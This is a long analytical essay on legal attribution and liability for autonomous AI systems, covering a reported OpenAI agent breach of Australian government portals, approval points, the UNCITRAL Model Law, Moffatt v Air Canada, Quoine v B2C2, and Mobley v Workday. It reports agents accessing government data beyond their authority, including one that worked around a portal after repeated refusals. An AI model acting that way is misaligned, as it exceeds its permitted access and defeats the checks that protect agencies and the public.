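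After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its old training runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

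Medicare was not the only target. When OpenAI apologised on 28 September, it named four agencies.

| Agency | What the agents obtained | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Public and non-public files from the Medicare statistics portal | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Survey totals | 10 September |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings and logs | 18 September |
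| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Apparently only public material | 24 September |

The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI emailed Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but Stanciuc lists login credentials among what the agent took. Even a company with records of every run can take months to find out what an agent did.

### How the company and the government described responsibility

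In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models accessing government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and for its own response, rather than blaming the agent. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October in slightly different words. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to".

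People use agents to avoid directing each step, so "not directed to" describes nearly everything an agent does, including the harmless searches that came before the breach. "Not authorised to" better describes what went wrong, because it refers to a limit on the agent's authority, regardless of what anyone had in mind when they wrote the instruction.

The government held the company responsible too, and much of its criticism was about the delay. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice and the use of a public mailbox. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach utterly unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor". Marles added that a taskforce Albanese had announced would investigate whether the breach violated Australian law.

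The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" and its later engagement constructive. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including incidents of misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time. It also found fault with the government's own processes, which were well tested for malicious attacks but not designed to recognise an incident like this one.

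*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. One recommendation suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they develop from causing harm, where harm results. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. None of these plans had become law by early December 2026.

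A failure-to-prevent offence would avoid having to classify the agent's steps. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to enter the portal, so a prosecutor who had to identify such a decision might not find one. Under the proposed offence, the prosecutor could ask what the company had done beforehand to keep the agent within limits. The data protection tests would not have helped because, on the evidence so far, the agent caused a national incident without making a decision about any individual. Liability to pay for harm raises separate issues.

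### Do approval points restore control?

Many people would first respond to such cases by making the agent ask before every significant step. That might well have worked for the florist, because the manager knew about the Sunday weddings and seeing her name on a draft notice could have reminded her of them. Approval points are valuable mainly because they let a person supply facts that the agent lacks, before the harm is done.

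The standard reply is that people who approve things all day stop reading them. The experiments and employers' practices described earlier support this, since reviewers largely followed moderately biased advice and barely looked at low-scoring candidates. The blog post *Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (ypyl, 2026) reports that Singapore's framework also treats automation bias as a risk of agents. But the experiments tested people choosing between candidates, not approving an agent's steps, so they can't show how quickly approvals become routine.

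The reply is a strong argument against approving every step but a fairly weak one against approving a few, because fewer approvals can give a person more control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three of the purchasing agent's 300 steps are harmful. Approving all 300 at one minute each would take the manager five hours, and a bored manager might catch one of the three. If the agent instead asked only about the 12 steps that commit the hotels to something or affect an outsider, and two of the harmful steps were among them, the manager could spend five minutes on each, finish in an hour, and have a good chance of catching both.

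That works only if somebody picks the right 12 steps. It would be unwise to let the agent pick them, because an agent that labels flowers "non-essential" may also treat the florist's notice as insignificant. The hotels could instead pick the steps using facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether a message goes to a supplier or an order exceeds a set amount. Each request should also show what the agent compared and what it left out.

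Approval points would have helped much less with the Medicare breach, because anyone listing the significant steps would leave out looking up statistics on a government website. Scale is also a problem, because OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and at one second each, a billion approvals would take one person more than 31 years without a break. Approval also depends on the agent stopping to ask, and this agent found a way around the portal after the portal had refused it several times.

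The agent therefore must not be able to skip approval, so separate software has to hold the message until a person releases it. The many steps that nobody will review have to be controlled by limiting what the agent can reach and checking its records soon enough to act on them. The hotels could combine the two by holding every cancellation notice for 24 hours. With a notice period of 30 days, the delay would make almost no difference, and the manager would have a whole working day to notice the florist's name.

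## Whose act it is when an automated system contracts unexpectedly

If nobody holds back the florist's notice and the agent sends it at 3am, she and the hotels need to know whether it ended her contract. Data protection law may let her contest the decision, but it doesn't settle whether the notice was the hotels' act. That is a question of attribution, which comes before any question of liability.

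The UN Commission on International Trade Law addresses this question directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The commission adopted the text in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Kern had no national enactment to study in *From Code to Consent*, so anyone hoping to rely on the Model Law would need to check whether their country has adopted it.

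### Oversight doesn't change the answer

The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL explains that the word "necessary" ensures that human oversight alone doesn't take a system outside the definition. If the purchasing manager could stop every notice, or even read them all, the hotels' agent would still be an automated system as long as the agent could work without the manager.

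Data protection law treats the manager's role very differently, because if the manager properly considered the notice, the decision would no longer be solely automated. The two approaches are compatible because they serve different purposes. The florist loses something if nobody considers her case, but whether the hotels are bound shouldn't depend on whether their manager was awake.

The definition covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL left out the words "autonomous" and "decision" in case they suggested that a machine has a will of its own. The Model Law refers instead to "actions", meaning any operation that a party may want to rely on, such as an offer, an acceptance or a notice ending a contract. Under Article 5, nobody can deny an action legal effect solely because no person reviewed it. This rule for contracts is the opposite of the mental process test in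 *Pintarich*.

### Finding the person behind the action

Article 7 attributes an action in four steps:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. It might be in a framework contract or in the rules of a trading platform.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
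4. Other law determines the consequences, including any liability.

The second step needs the most explanation, because several people may have a hand in one system. UNCITRAL wants courts to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Its guide suggests considering:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
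- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade customs and the parties' established practices.

That person need not know what the system did at each stage, and the court need not establish what they were thinking.

In the florist's case, the hotel group deployed the agent, set its target, gave it access to the contracts and stood to save £9,000. The developer may have had more influence over how the agent compared suppliers, but the developer had no dealings with the florist. The manager who gave the instruction was acting for the group, so under the ordinary law of agency the act is the group's. The notice is therefore legally the group's, even though none of its staff foresaw it.

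This binds the florist too, so she can't ignore the notice just because no human sent it, unless her contract requires a human to be involved. But the Model Law doesn't change data protection law, so the same notice could validly end her contract and still be a solely automated decision made without the required safeguards.

On a trading platform, the buyer and seller may both be using software that a third company operates. The Model Law distinguishes users from operators. Each user is responsible to the other for their own side of the trade, and either may have a separate claim against the operator if its software went wrong.

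### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal based much of its decision on the difference between attribution and liability. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back and applied for the discount within a week of booking the first flight, but Air Canada refused it.

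Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the website.

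That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline had not taken reasonable care, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that doing so had cost Moffatt money. Rivers accepted all three points and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls this a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". That is a fair criticism of the part about reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision gives little guidance on what care a company must take with a chatbot that may word every answer differently. The ruling that the chatbot's statement was the airline's own doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked.

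### When the other side should have known

Attribution can be harsh when a system does something its user had no reason to expect. Article 8 of the Model Law softens it by stopping the other party to the contract from relying on an action if two conditions are both met:

- The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

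UNCITRAL directs courts to consider the circumstances of the particular action. A person can know that a system sometimes makes mistakes without expecting the one it made. This answers a seller who might object that the first condition can never be met because anyone who uses AI expects surprises.

Suppose the hotels' buying system needs a part for an old lift. The market rate is £200, but the system offers £10,000. In its 2,000 previous orders, it never paid more than 10% above the market rate.

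In the first version, the seller is a salvage dealer who found the part in a demolished building. The dealer has never sold one, can find no published price, and knows that a hotel with a broken lift may pay a great deal to fix it. The hotels could not reasonably have expected the offer, but the dealer had no way of knowing that, so Article 8 doesn't help the hotels and they owe the full £10,000.

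In the second version, the seller is a specialist who sells the same part every week and quoted the hotels £200 the day before. Both conditions are now met, so the specialist can't hold the hotels to the order. Article 8 doesn't turn it into an order at £200, so the hotels would have to agree a new price if they still wanted the part.

If the system had overpaid just as badly twice last month and the hotels had left it running, they could reasonably have expected another such overpayment. The first condition would fail, so Article 8 would not protect them even from the specialist, although the ordinary law of mistake might.

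The rule leaves the £9,800 loss with the hotels unless the salvage dealer was trying to profit from an error it recognised or should have recognised. That seems right, because the hotels chose the system and could have capped its offers at £500, while the dealer did nothing wrong.

States can nevertheless omit Article 8. During the drafting, some thought it unnecessary because the existing law of mistake can deal with unexpected outputs. They also thought a special rule might interfere with that law or with trade customs. The article also applies only when an automated system is involved, which conflicts with UNCITRAL's general aim of having the same contract law whatever the medium. If an employee had mistakenly offered £10,000 in a letter, the specialist would have known just as much, but a different rule would apply.

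Kern warns that countries may adopt the article unevenly if it is optional. The same order might then bind the hotels in one country but not in another, which is a drawback in a text meant to harmonise trade law.

The second version is harder to decide if the specialist's own software accepts the offer within a second and nobody sees the price, because it's then unclear what the specialist "knew".

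### Quoine and the 250-fold price

The leading case on contracts between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users could trade. B2C2 traded on the exchange using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

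On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to keep the software running. On 19 April the software began offering ether at about that price, when the market rate was around 0.04 bitcoin.

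Meanwhile, the shortage of orders led Quoine's platform to calculate that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", but Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

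Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two traders had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known. Under Singapore common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew. A court can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules meant to prevent unjust results, if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

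Four of the five judges rejected both arguments. They held that the traders had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts. Even if that kind of mistake counted, B2C2 had not known about it.

To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority considered Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Both sides' software was deterministic and did what its programmers had told it to do, and nobody on either side knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

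The evidence favoured him. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had reduced it from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, thought trades at that price were unlikely, and knew nothing about Quoine's fault. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" to have known of the traders' mistake.

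Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake at common law, but thought the court should grant relief in equity. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood if they had known the circumstances. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) recounts his view that any such trader would at once have seen a fundamental breakdown, and that it was unconscionable to keep the profit. When B2C2 saw the trades the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Nobody else had acquired an interest in the bitcoin, and the trades were easy to reverse.

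The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards. It added that the traders had chosen a way of contracting that gives nobody a final check of the terms, and that a court should not treat them as if they had dealt in person on a trading floor.

The majority's argument for certainty is strong, because one automated trade can lead to thousands more before anyone notices a problem. But Lord Mance's approach would reverse only trades that had not yet affected anyone else, and B2C2 would have lost nothing but a windfall. The majority's test is also awkward because a more thoughtful programmer could have been worse off under it. It helped B2C2 that Boonen had not thought in any detail about how a trade at his fallback price might come about. Lord Mance's test, though, gets harder to apply as the price gets less absurd. Hardly anyone would pay 250 times the market rate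 on purpose, but someone in a hurry might pay twice the market rate.

Article 8 might not have settled the case. Its second condition depends on what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation should have known. The mistake would be obvious to someone watching the trades, but someone who had left a program running overnight would know nothing about it. UNCITRAL says courts should judge the first party's expectations at the time of the action, but doesn't say when to judge the other party's knowledge. B2C2 could also have argued that, by accepting Quoine's "irreversible" rule, the traders had agreed to give up Article 8's protection.

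### If the software had learned

The majority relied heavily on the software being deterministic. Suppose instead that B2C2's program learns to set its own prices and, after months of trading, starts making absurdly high offers because they sometimes succeed when an exchange is short of orders. No programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoin or knew that the program would offer it.

B2C2 would win easily on the majority's main question, because its programmer had no relevant knowledge or purpose. This result is strange because software that has learned to profit from other people's mistakes would be safer from legal challenge than a fixed price meant as a precaution.

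Cheong and Zou explain why a programmer's state of mind is a poor guide here. Programmers may choose a model's architecture and training data without controlling the patterns it learns. The company that deploys the model may have bought it and have no access to the code. Another program may have written part of that code.

Part of the majority's method can still be used, though. The judges also counted what the person running the software learned before the contract, and they required knowledge only of the type of mistake, not its details. Suppose a B2C2 employee reviews the month's results, sees that most of the profit came from ten trades at more than 50 times the market rate, and leaves the program running. B2C2 then knows what its software is doing, whoever programmed it. The Singapore Court of Appeal also treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, so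 refusing to open the report would not reliably protect B2C2.

For learning systems, courts should therefore focus on the operator and what the operator's records would have shown. This approach does not cover the first absurd trade, which happens before there is any pattern to notice. Lord Mance's test could cover that trade, because it does not depend on what anyone intended when they built the software.

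UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The drafters left the matter to judges because legal requirements vary so much.

### Repairing mistake or using unconscionability

Scholars disagree about whether the existing doctrine of mistake is good enough, and Cheong and Zou's survey includes several of their positions. Alexander Loke thinks the *Quoine* majority was faithful to the theory behind common-law mistake. Under that theory, an agreement depends on what the parties outwardly agreed, so the doctrine covers only mistakes about terms. Harsimar Dhanoa objects to treating the programmer as separate from the contracting party. On this view, the programmer is more like the party's lawyer, and the party's own knowledge is what matters, especially if it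 chose a common off-the-shelf tool. Vincent Ooi would put the risk of software failure on whoever deploys the software, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

Ooi's proposal gives much the same results as Article 8 in the lift-part example. It also suggests that a country with a flexible law of mistake could reach those results without enacting the article.

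According to Kern, the prevailing view in Germany is that AI is its user's tool. By putting the system to work, the user shows a general intention to make contracts, and this intention covers whatever the system does. This view makes it simple to attribute an order to the hotels, but it doesn't help when the specialist recognises the order as a mistake.

Cheong and Zou prefer to adapt unconscionability, the doctrine that stops a stronger party from exploiting a weaker one. Under the traditional doctrine, a claimant must usually show a special disadvantage that the other party knew about and exploited. They argue that a customer facing an opaque pricing system may be at such a disadvantage, and that courts should ask whether the company ought to have known that the system would leave a whole class of customers unable to protect their interests.

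They see a promising model in the Australian Consumer Law, which can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody identifies a particular victim. In *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a college had removed two controls from its enrolment process. One reduced the risk of misconduct by course advisers, and the other stopped unsuitable students from staying enrolled long enough to incur a debt. The High Court of Australia held that it was unconscionable for the college to remove these controls when it knew the risks. By the same reasoning, a company that switched off the checks on its pricing software could be responsible for the system it created, even if no executive intended any particular price.

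This would work well against a business that designs or tolerates an exploitative system. It would be much less help to the traders in *Quoine*, who were not obviously weaker than B2C2, or to the hotels that overpaid a salvage dealer. Those cases involve an accident rather than exploitation, so the law still needs a rule on mistake.

### Agreeing on surprises in advance

Businesses can address this question in their own contracts without waiting for courts or legislators. The European Law Institute, which proposes reforms to European law, is working with UNCITRAL on model terms for them to use. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026. The institute had not adopted it, so readers should check for a later version before using it.

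The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". An action is unexpected if it:

- falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract (option A)
- was not reasonable for the parties to expect (option B)
- departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract (option C).

The choice of definition could decide who pays for the lift part. Suppose the contract sets no price limit but allows the hotels to set one in their software, and they choose £500. The £10,000 offer is probably not unexpected under the first definition, because buying lift parts is what the contract is for, but it is unexpected under the other two. If an employee had typed £50,000 as the limit by mistake, the offer would not be unexpected under the third definition, because the system would have stayed within its settings.

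The parties then choose one of four rules on attribution. All four start by making the user bear the legal effects of the system's actions, but they treat unexpected actions differently.

| Rule | What happens to an unexpected order | Can the salvage dealer still enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | It does not bind the hotels. | No. |
| B | The hotels must object promptly, and both parties may agree that the order doesn't bind. | Probably, because the dealer can refuse to agree. |
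| C | It does not bind the hotels, who must promptly notify the dealer that they reject it. They can also choose to accept it. | Only if the hotels accept it. |
| D | It does not bind the hotels if they promptly say so. | Only if the hotels fail to give prompt notice. |

Under rules A, C and D, the dealer can lose the sale even if it could not have known about the mistake, so these rules protect the user far more than Article 8 does. Businesses may want that protection. For example, two companies that trade every day might each prefer to release the other from the occasional absurd order.

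Rule C has a flaw, however, because it lets the user keep good surprises and reject bad ones. Suppose a manufacturer's system buys copper at £7,350 a tonne, above the contract's limit of £7,000. The manufacturer can accept the order if the market price reaches £7,600 that afternoon and reject it if the price falls to £6,900. The seller bears the loss either way, and the only limit is how soon the manufacturer must give notice for it to count as "prompt". Rule D allows some of the same behaviour, since a manufacturer that wants the copper can stay silent.

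Sellers could reduce the problem by defining "prompt" as within one hour, or by adding Article 8's second condition so that they lose an order only if they should have recognised the mistake. But Kern points out that less experienced businesses may struggle to negotiate clauses on attribution. A sole trader like the florist would probably have to accept whichever rule the hotels chose.

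## Liability for harm nobody foresaw

Two businesses can agree in advance who will pay for unforeseen harm. A rejected job applicant usually has no contract with the employer, let alone the developer of its hiring tool, so any compensation has to come from the general law of liability, even if the tool's action counts as the employer's own. Some philosophers doubt that it is just to make anyone pay when a learning system does something nobody could have predicted.

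### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for this doubt is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle normally and burns the house down, they are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user never accepted that risk. An operating manual, even an unwritten one like the candle's, transfers control to users by letting them know what to expect.

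Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a robot dog that works out that galloping makes its battery last longer, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop and the parents didn't ask for it. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
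2. When a machine learns in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.
4. Society can't give the machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias supports the claim about prediction with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and a system that learns by trial and error must make some mistakes in use to improve.

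Control matters more for blame than for liability. Matthias mostly treats the two together, but the law often makes people pay for things they didn't control. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, however well it chose and trained the driver. The employer may have done nothing wrong, but it profits from the deliveries and can insure against accidents. Hardly anyone wants to exempt this employer, as we would have to if liability without control were always unjust.

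Manufacturers can often foresee the kinds of harm a learning machine may cause, even when nobody can predict its particular outputs. The manufacturer of a robot dog that is free to change how it walks can know that the dog may end up going too fast around children, and can limit its speed, without knowing that it will run into a child in the hall next Tuesday. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A brewery that knows one in 10,000 of its bottles will shatter knows enough to use thicker glass, even though it doesn't know which bottle it will be.

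As Matthew Lavy pointed out, in most real cases somebody chose to use the machine, even if nobody could control what it did. Matthias's answer is that society can't do without such machines. That is plausible for one of the paper's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, but much less so for a hiring tool that saves a recruiter two weeks of reading. Even when society's need for a technology is a reason to allow it, that need doesn't justify leaving the people it hurts uncompensated. Britain and the US, for example, both encourage vaccination and run schemes to compensate the few people whom vaccines seriously injure.

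A narrower gap remains when a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, although everyone took reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame, but courts and legislators still have to decide who bears the cost.

### How much somebody has to foresee

In negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of damage. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the damage would happen.

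In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion badly burned him. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a lamp might obviously burn a child. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided a year later, somebody had knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, even though a splash of hot liquid was foreseeable.

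The cases are hard to reconcile because foreseeability depends so much on how the harm is described. The same is true of AI: any harm from a tool's errors is foreseeable if it is described as "the tool will make mistakes", but almost none is if the description is as specific as "the third retraining will take eight points off applicants with career gaps".

A sensible test would be whether a careful person could have used the description to decide what to check or prevent. For example, "a retrained tool may start rejecting people for something irrelevant" suggests comparing the old version with the new one, whereas "AI is unpredictable" suggests no precaution. By this test, the career-gap penalty was a foreseeable kind of harm, especially since Amazon's experience with its hiring model was well known. Courts have not adopted the test, but it fits the purpose of negligence law, which is to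 make people take reasonable precautions.

### Causation and states of mind

The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, considers how autonomy complicates causation and mental states, on which liability often depends. It proposes no reforms.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. For the factual part, a claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is harder when several firms supply parts of a system and nobody can see how it reached its output. To prove that an update to a scoring tool lowered their score from 45 to 37, an applicant would need somebody to have kept the previous version and to run the application through it again.

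For the legal part of causation, a court decides whether something else broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A stranger's free and deliberate act often breaks it, and a defendant might argue that an autonomous system's choice should too. That argument ought to fail in most cases, because a company that sets a system to choose its own steps has created the risk that the system will choose badly.

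A different problem arises with wrongs that require a person to have known or intended something. Suppose a dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a used car has had one owner when it has had five. If a salesperson had said this knowing it was false, the customer could sue the dealer for fraud. But the chatbot has no knowledge in the legal sense, and nobody at the dealer knew about the statement. The customer may still be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Jake Moffatt did, but the dealer can defend itself by showing that it took care. This problem has little to do with foresight, since dealers know that chatbots sometimes get things wrong.

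In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards and place the duties on the people and companies that design and use them. They also argue that using an AI in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

In the car example, a court would ask whether the dealer had taken reasonable steps to prevent false statements. The court would have difficulty choosing what to compare the chatbot with, because the chatbot might make a tenth as many false statements as a salesperson but include some that no salesperson would make. A court could reasonably use the chatbot's overall error rate to decide whether the dealer should have deployed it, and then ask whether an easy check, such as comparing its answers with the car's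 records, would have caught the errors a salesperson would not make.

### Laws that stop defendants blaming the machine

California has ruled out one version of the responsibility gap by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. They cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be making this kind of argument about its chatbot.

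The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to compensation, so claimants still have to prove their case in the usual way, and defendants can still argue that:

- the AI's output didn't cause the harm
- the harm was not foreseeable
- somebody else was partly or entirely at fault.

In California, the robot dog's manufacturer could no longer argue that the dog itself caused the harm. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the gallop, and it might use the same evidence about how the dog learned. Judges will have to decide when a defendant is using this evidence to dispute foreseeability and when it is just blaming the machine. The law stops anyone from treating the AI as the responsible party, but a court could still reach Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible.

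Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 an employer there can't defend a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee a win for the employer. Connecticut's rule may help rejected applicants more than California's law does, because many discrimination claims don't require the employer to have foreseen the harm.

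### Suing the supplier: *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case about the supplier of a hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1.50am, less than an hour after he applied.

Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate impact claims continue. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Mobley therefore doesn't need to show that Workday foresaw the results.

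The plaintiff needs a reason why Workday should be liable for other companies' hiring. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts for another. If an employer delegates a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can be liable too.

Workday argued that its tool only applied the employers' own criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the court thought Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software did more than apply criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. This distinction resembles the one between the ICO's payment-card rule and its lettings platform. The court also refused to treat software and human decision-makers differently. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is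 Subject to Title VII* reports the court's warning that doing so could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

The latest ruling on the claims came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday wanted its liability under California's employment discrimination law to depend on whether its customers were liable. Judge Rita Lin instead held that an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She also let another claimant, Jill Hughes, argue that hiring tools can treat medical leave as a sign of illness, which is very close to penalising career gaps. She dismissed a new race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff because the claimants had added them without permission.

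These rulings decided only whether the case could continue, so the court assumed the allegations were true. It has not found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in the filings, which are covered in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine each job separately. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

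Workday also argues that the claimants got the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because most job applications fail. An individual applicant's results would look much the same even if the tool made rejection noticeably more likely.

If the claims are separated, it may be impossible to prove bias. In the hiring example, the career-gap penalty left 194 of 500 women and 206 of 500 men under consideration. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 44% of the time. If 40 employers each had these results, the combined difference would almost never arise by chance. But combining the results makes sense only if the tool does much the same thing at each employer. Workday argues that it doesn't, because each customer chooses and configures the features.

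The supplier's bias tests might show more, but claimants may not see them. Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its tests because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. This protection may encourage companies to test their tools. It also lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the best evidence of what it knew from the people suing it.

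### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will make it easier for people physically injured by software to get compensation. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

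Suppose a manufacturer sells Matthias's robot dog in January 2027, and the dog learns to gallop in June. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A court deciding whether the dog is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that can still update the dog would therefore struggle to escape liability by arguing that the dog learned to gallop after the sale.

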